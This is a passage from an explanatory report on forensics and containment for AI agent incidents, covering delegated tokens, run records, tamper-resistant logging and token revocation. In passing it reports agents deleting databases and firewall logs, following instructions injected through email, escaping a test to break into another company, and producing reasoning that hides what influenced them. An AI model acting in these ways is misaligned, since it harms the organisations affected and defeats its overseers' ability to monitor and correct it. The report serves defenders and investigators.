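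But she shouldn't treat that history as proof. Jones and colleagues describe the earlier actors as "informational only" and forbid services from considering them when deciding whether to allow a request. McGuinness adds that an earlier actor's name in a reissued token doesn't mean the latest issuer has authenticated that actor, since it may have copied the name from the previous token. The investigator should look for the same step in the travel agent's own logs, or in the records of the server that issued its token.

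The rule also affects containment. Suppose a responder at the booking company learns that the travel agent has been following injected instructions, and blocks it by name at a service the booking tool uses. Requests that began with the travel agent can still get through, because the service is supposed to base access decisions only on Alice and the booking tool. The responder needs to block the travel agent at an earlier point, where it is still the current actor, or have its authorization server stop issuing tokens to it.

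One draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces many of the internet's technical standards, would make the history more reliable. It points out that token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate a delegation path over several exchanges, and proposes six formats for doing so. Some would make the chain verifiable, and some would disclose only part of it to protect privacy.

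### Other records that name both parties

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a feature called source identity that can serve a similar purpose. People and programs in AWS often work by assuming a role, which is a set of permissions they hold temporarily. Many may use the same role, so the role's name alone doesn't identify who acted. When someone assumes a role, her software or her company's sign-in system can attach a source identity, such as her username. AWS then records this identity in the log entry for each action taken in that session. Nobody can change it during the session, and it carries over if the session is used to assume another role.

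If a company gives an agent a role that nothing else uses, and sets the source identity to the person who made the request, each log entry will identify both the agent and the person. But if the agent's own software supplies the username at the start of the session, a faulty or compromised agent could supply the wrong one. Administrators can make the role require a source identity and restrict which names it accepts, but if the agent serves fifty people, the role has to accept all fifty names.

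Programmers have a simpler way to record an agent's part in their work. Most track changes to their code with Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with an author's name and a message. By convention, a line beginning "Co-authored-by" at the end of the message credits someone else, and sites such as GitHub display both names. Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, can add this line to credit themselves, so the history shows both the developer and the agent.

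The line helps when a team wants to find every change an agent contributed to. It is much weaker evidence than a signed token, because it is ordinary text that anyone can add, leave out or delete before sharing the commit. Even a signed commit may not show who wrote it if the agent can use the developer's signing key. The line also doesn't show which parts of the change the agent wrote. Commits record only changes to files, so the request that deleted PocketOS's database would not have appeared in any of them.

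### Standards work and adoption

The basic tools for delegation already exist. South says OAuth works well when a person is present and her agent uses tools inside one organisation. The white paper calls for agents to use delegated authority instead of impersonating users, and warns that suppliers could develop incompatible ways of doing this. An OpenID Foundation working group is developing a common way for services to send access decisions to a central system, which is a convenient place to record both the person's name and the agent's.

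Much of the IETF's work on agents applies existing standards to them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity, describes how to use OAuth and existing methods of identifying workloads instead of inventing new protocols. According to the draft's IETF page, a working group has adopted it and replaced it with a version under the group's name. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, which may still change a great deal before the IETF approves it.

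McGuinness's proposal is at an earlier stage. It is one person's draft and expires on 1 November 2026 unless he renews it. He wants every delegated token to describe the actor in the same way, including who assigned its name and whether it is an AI agent. He says many systems now identify the acting agent by its client ID, the identifier an app receives when its developer registers it with an authorization server. If one registered app runs several agents, they all have the same client ID, so a responder can't use it to tell which agent acted, as with a shared account.

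The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft that is no longer active, would have let an app name the agent it wanted a user to authorise, so that the user could consent to only that agent.

There is little firm evidence of how many organisations use delegated tokens for their agents. The tokens are available from at least one large supplier, since Microsoft's Entra can issue them. But South wrote in October 2025 that agents often act indistinguishably from users, and McGuinness reported in April 2026 that systems were relying on their suppliers' own conventions. These are observations by people who build identity systems, not survey results, but they suggest that responders should not yet expect to find delegated tokens in use.

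### How the agent's name gets lost

Even a correct delegated token doesn't guarantee that the log will identify the agent. The general standard for this kind of token requires software to ignore any claim it doesn't understand. A mail service that wasn't designed with agents in mind may therefore read the manager's name, skip the "act" claim and record only her. The log then looks the same as if the agent had used her login.

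A service can also use the "act" claim to decide whether to allow a request but fail to record the claim in its log. Companies can test for both faults before they need the evidence by having an agent perform a harmless action, such as moving one message, and checking whether the agent's name appears in the service's log.

If an older service can't handle delegated tokens, South suggests putting a gateway in front of it that checks the agent's token and exchanges it for the simple API key the service accepts. This lets a company apply modern access rules to old software, but the service's log will contain only the key. The gateway therefore has to record the person, the agent and the request. Investigators also have to know that the gateway's log exists, because if they start with the service's log, they may conclude that the gateway did everything.

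The same loss can occur in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way of connecting AI models to tools. An agent sends its request to an MCP server, which often passes it to another service, such as a sales database. MCP has rules for how the agent proves its authority to the server but, according to South, doesn't yet fully standardise how the server proves its authority to the next service, so developers often build their own method. If a developer gives the server one API key for the sales database, the database receives the same key whichever person or agent made the request.

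When an agent acts in another organisation's systems, that organisation has to decide whether to trust it. The booking company can read the travel agent's name in Alice's token, but it can't inspect the employer's systems to find out what the agent is or who controls it. Its authorization server may also issue a new token that leaves out the earlier names. According to the IETF (2026), a draft on preserving identity across organisations had reached its final call for comments, due by 11 May 2026. Even with a common format, the companies would still have to agree on which agents to accept and whose assurances about them to trust. McGuinness deliberately leaves that decision to them.

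Even a complete record of names shows only that the manager gave the agent authority over her mail, not that she asked it to delete forty messages. South points out that a click on a button is a clear sign of what a user wants, whereas an agent has to interpret a sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a draft from an author at Alibaba, proposes including evidence of the user's consent in the delegation. That would help to show what the manager agreed to, though people could still dispute whether a broad agreement to "tidy my inbox" covered the deletions.

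### Agents with several users or none

Delegation is simplest when one person is waiting for one agent to finish a task. A team may instead put an agent in a group chat, where a junior analyst and the finance director both give it instructions. If the agent uses the director's authority to answer him, the analyst can read the reply and may learn what is in files she isn't allowed to open. If it uses only the permissions that everyone in the chat has, it may be unable to do the director's work. South says no popular protocol yet supports agents shared by people with different permissions.

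Other agents work when nobody is there. Suppose the manager tells her agent in January to file invoices every night, and in June it files one from a fraudster. The token correctly identifies her as the person whose authority the agent used, but she was asleep and may have forgotten that the agent existed. If she has since left the company, closing her account may stop a job that others depend on, but leaving it open lets a former employee keep her access.

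One remedy is to ask the user for approval when the agent reaches a risky step. South describes an existing OpenID method in which an agent's request triggers a notification on the user's phone. The notification can describe the action, and the agent can carry on with other work while it waits. Each answer becomes part of the audit trail. But someone with many agents could receive thousands of these requests, and South expects people to start approving them by reflex. A log showing that the manager tapped "approve" at 7:01, 7:02 and 7:03 would be poor evidence that she had understood what she was approving.

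Some scheduled work, such as checking servers for faults every ten minutes, has no natural human requester. Putting an employee's name on each check would make the log less accurate, because she didn't ask for them. South accepts that an agent acting on its own needs its own credentials, permissions and audit trail, and that the same agent may switch between independent work and work for a user. The agent could use its own identity for the scheduled checks and a delegated token when an engineer asks it to restart a server. If the services record both kinds of token properly, an investigator can tell from a log entry whether to begin with the engineer or with the agent's schedule.

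## The case for relying on a record of the agent's run

Even when a delegated token identifies the right person and the right agent, a responder may be unable to explain what happened. If hidden instructions in an email lead the finance director's agent to send out the salary spreadsheet, the file server's log correctly records the director and the agent but not the email. From that entry alone, the responder can't tell whether the director asked for the transfer, the agent misunderstood him, or an outsider planted the instruction.

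Some specialists would therefore rely mainly on the run record. In this case it would contain the director's request to go through his email, the text of the hostile message and the tool call that came next. A responder could use it to find the message, which she could not have done from the names in the server's log. She could then delete the message and search other mailboxes for copies.

Run records also let an organisation look for incidents that nobody noticed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact, two hadn't detected the activity. Anthropic could search for these cases only because it still had evidence of each run.

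NIST's report on its May workshop lists records of an agent's run as a technical priority. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what goes on inside an AI system between a request and an action.

### Where an agent leaves evidence

When the director's agent sends the spreadsheet, it leaves traces in at least five places, and they differ in what they can prove.

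| Layer | What its records can prove | How long they last | Whether the agent could alter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model:** the provider's record of requests | Which model received which text, and what it returned | As long as the provider chooses, and the customer may have no access | Not normally |
| **Harness:** the run record | What the agent read, which tools it called and what came back | From hours to years, depending on the product and its settings | Yes, if it can write to the place where the harness stores them |
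| **Host:** the operating system's logs, files and memory | Which programs ran and which files changed | Files may last until someone deletes the machine, but memory is lost at shutdown | Yes, if it has administrator rights and the machine keeps the only copy |
| **Network:** records from a gateway or firewall | Which addresses the machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent | Often days or weeks, because of the volume | Not if separate equipment keeps them, though it may find a route that avoids the equipment |
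| **Receiving system:** the log of the service that the agent used | Which request arrived, with which credential, and what it changed | As long as the service's operator chooses | Only if its permissions on that service extend to the log |

The run record is usually the best evidence of why an agent acted, but the receiving system's log is better evidence of what the agent changed. A harness might record that the agent asked to delete one draft, while the mail server's log shows that forty messages disappeared. Without the server's log, an investigator might never discover that the tool was faulty.

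Comparing the run record with server logs can also help identify a stolen credential. If the file server logged a request under the agent's name and the run record contains a matching tool call, the request probably came through the agent. If there is no matching call, a thief may have used the agent's key from somewhere else. But the run record may be incomplete, so the responder should check whether the request came from the agent's usual machine before concluding that the key was stolen.

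### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

The amount of evidence the harness leaves depends on the product. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers or on rented servers and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can send email, control a browser and run commands. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what OpenClaw leaves on disk. Gruber and Hilgert believe theirs is the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

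The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to find out where it might store data. They installed it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk they could copy. They carried out one action at a time, starting with the installation, and copied the disk after each. A program compared each copy with the one before it and listed the files that had appeared, disappeared or changed. After filtering out the operating system's routine activity, the researchers opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had told the assistant to do.

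Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The most informative files were the session transcripts, which contained the user's messages, the model's replies, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Other files held the agent's memory, scheduled jobs, current and earlier settings, and account credentials. Those credentials may still work, so an investigator who copies the folder should protect the copy.

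If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript but leaves it on the disk. The runtime logs can reveal tampering if they contain a tool call that is missing from the transcript, but they are easier to lose. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts up or when someone changes the logging settings, so a responder who restarts the agent to see whether the fault recurs could lose the log she needs.

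The transcripts are also imperfect evidence against the agent because they are in the user's own folder. An agent that can run commands as that user could edit them, unless the user has confined it to a sandbox (an environment with restricted access).

Gruber and Hilgert organise an investigation into five phases:

1. **Characterise the agent.** Establish which model, tools and permissions it had, and whether anyone had changed its settings.
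2. **Reconstruct its knowledge.** Work out which memories and files could have influenced it at the time.
3. **Trace its interactions.** Find out who could send it messages, what they sent and how much of its work they could see.
4. **Reconstruct its actions.** Build a timeline of tool calls, scheduled jobs and work passed to sub-agents.
5. **Attribute the actions.** Follow each important action back to whatever prompted it.

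In the last phase, an investigator can easily misread a transcript. When OpenClaw creates a sub-agent, the parent's instructions appear in the sub-agent's transcript under the role "user", as if a person had typed them. The investigator has to trace the sub-agent to its parent before concluding that a human made the request. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer and hides the tool calls, so a deletion recorded in the transcript doesn't prove that the user knew about it.

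### Four degrees of autonomy

Gruber and Hilgert propose that investigators classify each action in one of four ways: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it autonomously, or the evidence doesn't show which.

The manager's transcript can help an investigator classify the deletion of the forty messages from her mailbox. If it contains "delete these forty messages", she instructed the deletions. If she wrote "tidy my inbox", the agent interpreted her request. If she asked only for a summary of the week's meetings, the agent acted autonomously. If the transcript is missing, the investigator should classify the deletions as indeterminate. Without that category, the investigator would have to choose between the manager and the agent, and might guess.

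The scale doesn't fit every case. If the agent deleted the messages because of instructions in an email, the deletions were neither the manager's instruction nor the agent's own idea. Scheduled actions are also hard to classify. Gruber and Hilgert treat a scheduled action with no preceding user message as a sign of autonomy, but the manager may have set up the schedule herself months earlier. Investigators can deal with both problems by recording the source of the instruction as well as the degree of autonomy.

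The study also found limits that better organised transcripts wouldn't remove. OpenClaw doesn't store the full text that the model received at each step. It assembles that text from instructions, memory and other files, which may have changed by the time an investigator reads them. The same request can also leave different traces. An agent asked for a reminder might create a scheduled job or edit a file of tasks that it checks periodically, so the lack of a scheduled job doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder.

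Gruber and Hilgert examined one version of a fast-changing product on one operating system. They looked only at files on disk and didn't test how long the evidence lasts. Other products may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents. The researchers in that study recovered no structured record of tool calls. Their network captures showed connections to OpenAI, but encryption hid the messages. An organisation that plans to rely on run records should check that its harness writes them.

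### What an incident report should contain

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. An ordinary AI system may go wrong in a single exchange, but an agent can reach a harmful result through a long series of harmless-looking steps. The group therefore wants the report to cover the agent's whole path, including its messages and reasoning, the data it read and where that data came from, every change to its memory, and any messages between agents.

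For several items, the group wants to know both what the agent's design allowed and what happened. An agent may have had thirty tools but used only two. Its design may have required a person to approve each payment, but the employee using it had switched approvals off. A report based only on the design documents would miss both facts.

The report should also record the identity that the agent used for each tool call. An agent might open a file with the director's token and then send it from its own email account, so a single name at the top of the report could mislead investigators. With an identity for each call, they can see whether the company gave the agent the wrong access or the agent got around a control. But a run record can't fully replace good identity arrangements, because if ten agents share one key, every call will show the same key.

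Pustozerova and colleagues also list authentication tokens. Anyone who read a report containing a working token would gain the agent's access, so it would be safer to record a reference number for the token instead. The whole list is expert opinion, and the group leaves open which items should be mandatory.

### The October 2026 practices

The US government also wants better evidence, though mainly for a narrower set of agents. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance containing ten practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They wrote it primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say that companies deploying such agents may use it too.

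The practices deal with what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or measures for human oversight. An unauthorised payment can qualify, as can a computer break-in. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both kinds of incident.

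Actions that follow an injected instruction don't count as uninstructed, so investigators may need the run record to decide whether the definition applies. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, thinks this distinction is hard to apply. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article that BeyondTrust sponsored, the expert argued that usually nobody knows the agent's intention when an incident occurs. Investigators do have an identity, its permissions and a list of actions, so the expert advised them to ask first whose credentials the agent used. This is sensible for the first hour, when the priority is to stop the damage, but responders won't find a planted instruction by tracing the credential.

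The agencies ask operators to define what each agent may do and monitor for anything else. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that one suggested method is to place canaries in the agent's environment, such as a fake password that no agent has any reason to use. Any attempt to use the password reveals an agent acting outside its limits. Operators should also have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses, and adopt policies for shutting agents down if the monitors fail or are tampered with.

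The evidence practices include tamper-resistant logs and reliable timestamps, according to Lebanon24. The monitoring tools should be out of the agent's reach, and operators should record any action the agent attempted but the system refused. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its environment as far as an investigation requires, though this may conflict with stopping the agent quickly. A company that uses a model over the internet has no weights to preserve, but it can record the exact version.

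### Parnes's objection

Ariel Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the agencies don't include identity among the layers they name for monitoring. He also argues that the receiving system's log is the most important evidence because the agent doesn't write it. Parnes works for Mitiga, which sells incident response, so he has a commercial interest in persuading organisations to collect and investigate such logs.

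His first point applies to the list of monitoring layers more than to the document as a whole. The preparation section recommends managing credentials and limiting each agent's access to what its task requires. ExecutiveGov notes that the document also refers to a separate government report on protecting identity tokens. BeyondTrust's expert considered identity the strongest part of the guidance, while acknowledging that the agencies seldom use the word. But an operator could follow the advice on permissions without ever collecting sign-in logs or otherwise monitoring how an agent uses its access.

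Parnes's second point is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. A victim with evidence like this can check the operator's run record against its own instead of taking the operator's word for what happened.

However, an agent with administrator rights on the receiving system may be able to change that system's log, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of an agent deleting firewall logs. Even an unaltered log won't contain the instruction that led to the request. A log also helps only if someone examines it, and victims may not know they have been attacked, as with two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted.

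The agencies also ask operators to set up channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents and send information. Operators would benefit from asking for the relevant log entries as soon as a report arrives, before the affected organisation deletes them.

### A record that investigators can use

To be useful in an investigation, a run record needs a separate entry for each action. If the manager's mail agent tried to delete a message and a rule stopped it, the entry could look like this:

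```
{
  "trace_id": "7f3a91c2",
  "step": 14,
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:03:22.418Z",
  "agent": "mail-agent",
  "model_version": "model-x-2026-09-01",
  "config_version": "v37",
  "identity_used": "manager@example.com via mail-agent",
  "credential_id": "token-5521",
  "prompted_by": "email 88397",
  "tool": "mail.delete",
  "arguments": { "message": "88412" },
  "decision": "refused",
  "decided_by": "rule: deletions need approval",
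  "result": null
}
```

The trace identifier is a run number that the agent shares with its sub-agents. The harness creates it when the run begins and sends it with each request. If the services log it, a responder can search for that one value to find the agent's activity in the mail server, the file server and the sales database. The Trace Context web standard already defines how programs pass such an identifier along.

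A trace identifier doesn't prove who sent a request, because any program that has seen one can copy it. Another company's service may also ignore it or replace it with a new one. Investigators should use it to find related log entries, then check the credentials in those entries to determine who made the requests.

The "prompted_by" field is harder to fill in reliably. The harness can record which messages and documents it gave the model before the deletion, but not which of them influenced the model. It would be safer to list a reference to everything the model had received by that step and let the investigator judge. If the harness replaced earlier messages with a summary, it should store the summary too, since that is what the model read.

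The log should include refused actions, because they can be the earliest sign of trouble. If an agent is refused access to the payroll database and then finds another way in, it will look much less suspicious in a log that contains only the successful attempt. The harness should write one entry before it runs a tool and another when the result comes back. If the machine fails in between, the investigator can see from the unfinished entry that the action may have taken place.

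Timestamps are reliable only if the clocks agree. If the mail server's clock is three minutes slow, a deletion can appear to have happened before the manager asked for it. Machines can synchronise with a common time source, but small errors and delays remain, so the step number is a safer guide to the order of events within a run.

The model and configuration versions matter when a fault comes to light later. In SC Media's example, a customer asks a testing company, three months after a test, whether its runs used a configuration later found to be wrong. The company can answer only if it recorded the configuration and who approved it. Outsiders rarely get such details. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes AI security company Manifold Security's review of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend.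 Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. Some companies may have kept better records than they published.

### Protecting the record from the agent

The agent shouldn't be able to change any of these entries. The harness can send each one immediately to a separate append-only store, where its credentials allow adding entries but not editing or deleting them. Guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 for one stage of model training recommend write-once storage for agent transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The agent also must not have access to the credential that the harness uses to write to the store. Otherwise it could add false entries, even if it couldn't remove true ones.

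Hash chaining makes later changes easier to detect. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

```
fingerprint 1 = hash(entry 1)
fingerprint 2 = hash(entry 2 + fingerprint 1)
fingerprint 3 = hash(entry 3 + fingerprint 2)
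```

If someone alters entry 1, its fingerprint changes, and so do the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3. An investigator who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored version.

The chain of fingerprints exposes an altered entry only if the person who altered it couldn't also replace the stored fingerprints. Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite entry 1 and recalculate everything after it, or cut off the last fifty entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. To guard against this, the organisation can regularly send the newest fingerprint to a system that someone else controls. Even then, the chain can't prove that the harness recorded every action, or that an entry was true when it was written, since a compromised harness can produce a valid chain of false entries.

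### The agent's own explanations

A run record often contains the model's reasoning, which may appear to explain why the agent acted. Investigators should treat it as a claim to check, like the explanation Crane's agent gave after deleting the PocketOS database. Reasoning from before an action is somewhat better evidence than a later explanation, since the model didn't write it in reply to an accusation, but it can still be wrong or incomplete.

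Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw can store only the reasoning that the model's provider returns, and that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the original reasoning. They found one Gemini model's summaries informative, but they also cite research showing that models often fail to mention the cues that influenced their answers. An agent could follow an instruction in an email and then produce reasoning that never mentions the email.

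Training can make the problem worse. If a model is rewarded for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that the automated graders used in training not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

An investigator can test many of the agent's explanations against the rest of the record. If the agent wrote that the manager had asked it to remove duplicates, the record should contain her request, and the deleted emails should have copies. If it wrote that it had checked with her first, the record should contain her approval. When the investigator can't confirm a motive from the record, they can still report what the agent had read and what it did next.

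### Privacy and storage

Detailed run records take up a lot of space. BeyondTrust research, also reported by Lebanon24, found that coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request. The model's inputs can take up even more space, because a harness typically resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 words, the conversation is 200,000 words long after 100 steps, but storing every input in full would take about 10 million words. The harness can avoid most of this duplication by storing each new piece of text once and recording which pieces the model received at each step.

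The privacy problem is harder to reduce. A complete record of a mail agent's work contains much of its user's mailbox, including messages from people who don't know the agent exists. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that extensive logging can conflict with the principle in European data-protection law that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They also warn that an attacker might cause an incident at a rival company, hoping the incident report will reveal its secrets. A company therefore needs to decide separately what to store for investigators and what to disclose to anyone else.

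Deleting records early protects privacy but may destroy the evidence of a slow attack. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, under rules that start to apply in December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues note that this period could end before anyone recognises an attack that gradually planted instructions in an agent's memory. The Act also doesn't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation, so a company could comply and still lack the entries it needs.

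One compromise is to delete the text of messages and documents after a few months but keep the list of actions and the fingerprints for longer. If an old email becomes important, an investigator can compare the mail server's copy with the stored fingerprint to confirm that the agent read the same text. If no copy has survived, the investigator can't recover the text from the fingerprint.

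## Does a separate identity make isolation faster?

A run record can explain an incident, but someone still has to stop the agent. Supporters of separate identities expect them to help most at this step, because a responder can disable one account and leave everything else running. The time saved depends on how responders spend their time during an incident.

Isolating an agent after an alert takes four steps. Someone decides to cut the agent off. Responders list every credential it can use, then revoke those credentials. Finally, they wait for tokens already issued to stop working, because revoking a credential doesn't always cancel its tokens.

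### A worked example

Suppose the South American sales assistant starts sending customers each other's quotes while making 60 calls a minute to other systems. In one case, it has its own identity. In the other, it shares an account with the company's billing and stock-control software, so shutting down the account also stops that software. All the times in this example are invented.

| Part | Own identity | Shared account |
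|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Listing credentials | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Revoking them | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Waiting for issued tokens to expire | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| **Total** | **18 minutes** | **136 minutes** |
| **Calls made in that time** | **1,080** | **8,160** |

The separate identity accounts for only 68 minutes of the 118-minute gap. It saves 40 minutes of deciding, because nobody has to find out what else will stop or look for a manager willing to halt billing. It saves 28 minutes of listing, because the responder doesn't have to work out which of the shared account's keys the assistant holds. Revoking takes a minute either way.

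The other 50 minutes come from how long the tokens last, which a company can set whether or not the agent has its own identity. Ten-minute tokens on a shared account would cut the total to 86 minutes, or 5,160 calls, while an agent with its own identity could still have tokens that last an hour.

If every service stopped accepting the assistant's tokens as soon as the responder revoked them, the ten-minute wait would disappear. Isolating the assistant under its own identity would then take 8 minutes, during which it would make 480 calls. With the same improvement, isolating it under the shared account would take 76 minutes, because deciding and listing take up most of that time.

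An agent with its own identity can still be slow to stop. If nobody knows who is allowed to shut down the sales assistant and the decision takes 45 minutes, the total time to stop it rises from 18 minutes to 58.

The sum is a simplification because the parts may overlap. Responders can revoke the credentials they know about while they look for the rest. The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, since the PocketOS deletion took a single request. No isolation procedure would have been quick enough to stop it, so a company has to rely on limits it set beforehand to protect against a mistake like that.

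### Listing the credentials

The two-minute figure for listing depends on someone having kept a good inventory. In the article that Lebanon24 summarised, BeyondTrust's expert suggested measuring an organisation's readiness by how fast it can identify every credential a given agent could use. Many would probably do badly. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, his slides for NIST's May workshop, Saul says that AI systems create service accounts, API keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders work from, so responders can't tell how far a compromise reaches or how to revoke the access.

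An inventory also goes out of date. Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope calls the growth of an agent's access after its approval "authority drift". A developer connects the agent to one more tool to solve an immediate problem, or gives it broad access because that is quicker to set up, and nobody reviews its total access. In a Netskope-sponsored survey of 275 US federal IT and security leaders, only 24% reported high or complete visibility into the API traffic through which agents act.

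A separate identity doesn't prevent any of this. The sales assistant may have one official account and also hold a key that a developer pasted into its settings in March. A responder who disables the official account and sees no new entries in its log could easily think she has isolated the agent, even though it can still use the key.

Some of these keys belong to other companies, and only the issuer can cancel them. Lebanon24 describes a leak at OpenCode, whose hosted service stored its users' keys for AI providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenCode said the leak affected 1.4% of users. Some users reported unauthorised charges of several hundred dollars to $1,700 in a single night. OpenCode couldn't revoke the keys itself, so each account holder had to do it with the provider. Account holders who hadn't heard about the leak had no reason to do so.

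### Why access can outlast a revoked login

In the hotel example, the desk can cancel a lost card early only if the locks check with the desk. A cheaper lock reads only the expiry time stored on the card, so a card that expires at noon on Friday will open it until then, even if the desk has cancelled the card.

Many access tokens work like that card. These self-contained tokens hold the user's or agent's name, permissions and expiry time, and are signed by the server that issued them. A service can check the signature without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even if the issuer is offline. However, this check doesn't show whether the token has been revoked. The OAuth standards include a way to revoke tokens, but AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for research computing, points out that it doesn't necessarily apply to signed tokens that a service verifies offline.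 Packt's *Managing tokens*, a chapter on the sign-in software Keycloak, warns that applications may go on accepting a token after its session has ended.

If a responder cancels only the access token, the agent's software can use the refresh token to get another within moments. The responder needs to revoke the refresh token and then wait for the last access token to expire.

Some services check a token only at the start, then open their own session, which might last eight hours. Revoking the token doesn't end that session, so the responder must also end it at the service.

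A copied API key may never expire. Teams sometimes respond to a leak by rotating the key, which means creating a new one and moving their software to it, but this doesn't help if the old key still works. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with non-human identities, distinguishes rotation from revocation, which disables the old key. It adds that revoking a token shared by several systems can cause outages while other copies remain valid.

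Sub-agents with their own credentials may also keep running after the sales assistant stops. The responder should remove the assistant's ability to create sub-agents before going through the existing ones, or new ones may appear while she works.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid for federal agencies and cloud providers, treats weak revocation as a continuing risk, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

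### Shortening the wait

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. The practitioners' guide *token revocation* recommends that access tokens last between 5 and 15 minutes and that the refresh token be replaced after every use. If a thief and the real agent both hold the same refresh token, one of them will eventually present it after the server has replaced it. The server can treat that as a sign of theft and revoke every token descended from that token. The real agent loses its access too, but its owner finds out that something is wrong.

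The guide also overstates the problem when it says that a signed access token can't be revoked before it expires. A service can check a list of revoked tokens, or it can use token introspection, which means sending each token to the authorization server to confirm that it is still active before accepting it. With introspection, the agent's next call fails once a responder has revoked its token.

Introspection adds a network request to every call. A thousand agents making 60 calls a minute would generate a thousand checks a second. Services often reduce the load by storing each answer for perhaps 30 seconds, so a revoked token can keep working for that long. The company also has to decide what services do when the authorization server is down. Refusing every token they can't check stops all work, but accepting them lets an attacker who can overload the server use revoked tokens again.

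The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is an OpenID Foundation standard for messages between the systems that issue access and the services that accept it, which avoids a check on every call. When a responder ends the sales assistant's session, the sign-in system sends a "session revoked" message to each subscribed service, which can then drop the session at once. But both sides need to support CAEP, and the receiving service decides how to respond to a message, so a company can't assume that a small supplier's booking tool will react.

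Amazon Web Services has a blunter method for its roles. Temporary credentials for a role can last up to twelve hours, and AWS doesn't cancel them one at a time. Instead, an administrator adds a rule to the role that denies every request made with credentials older than a chosen moment:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {
      "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T14:20:00Z"
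    }
  }
}
```

AWS checks this rule on each request, so nobody has to wait for the credentials to expire. But the rule applies to everyone who took on the role before 14:20. If twelve engineers and a nightly backup share the role with the agent, they all lose access, and the backup may fail halfway through. The engineers can take on the role again and carry on, but so can the agent, unless the administrator has already removed its permission to use the role.

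A role that only the agent uses avoids the disruption. A company that must share the role can write a narrower rule that denies sessions with a particular source identity, the name that AWS attaches to a session when it starts. This works only if every session has an accurate source identity.

IDPro, a professional body for people who manage digital identity, considers real-time revocation ideal and says organisations without it need to choose token lifetimes carefully. For agents, that probably means deciding how many more calls the company could tolerate after it revokes access. An agent that makes 60 calls a minute can make 3,600 during the life of an hour-long token.

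### Other ways to stop an agent

Responders don't have to begin with credentials. Three other measures are common, and each leaves something running.

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disabling one tool** | Calls the agent makes through that tool | Its other tools, another route to the same service, or a thief who has the key | Other agents that use the tool |
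| **Blocking outbound network traffic** | Everything the agent's machine sends | A thief on another machine, and jobs that other services have already accepted | Other programs on the machine |
| **Suspending a person's account** | New sign-ins under that person's name | Open sessions, and keys that don't depend on the sign-in | The person, and anything else running under the login |

Disabling one tool disrupts the agent's work the least. If the manager's mail agent is deleting messages it shouldn't, a responder can remove its delete tool and let it keep sorting. This is reasonable when the fault is narrow and the responder understands it. But if the agent can also run commands on a computer, it may reach the mail server that way.

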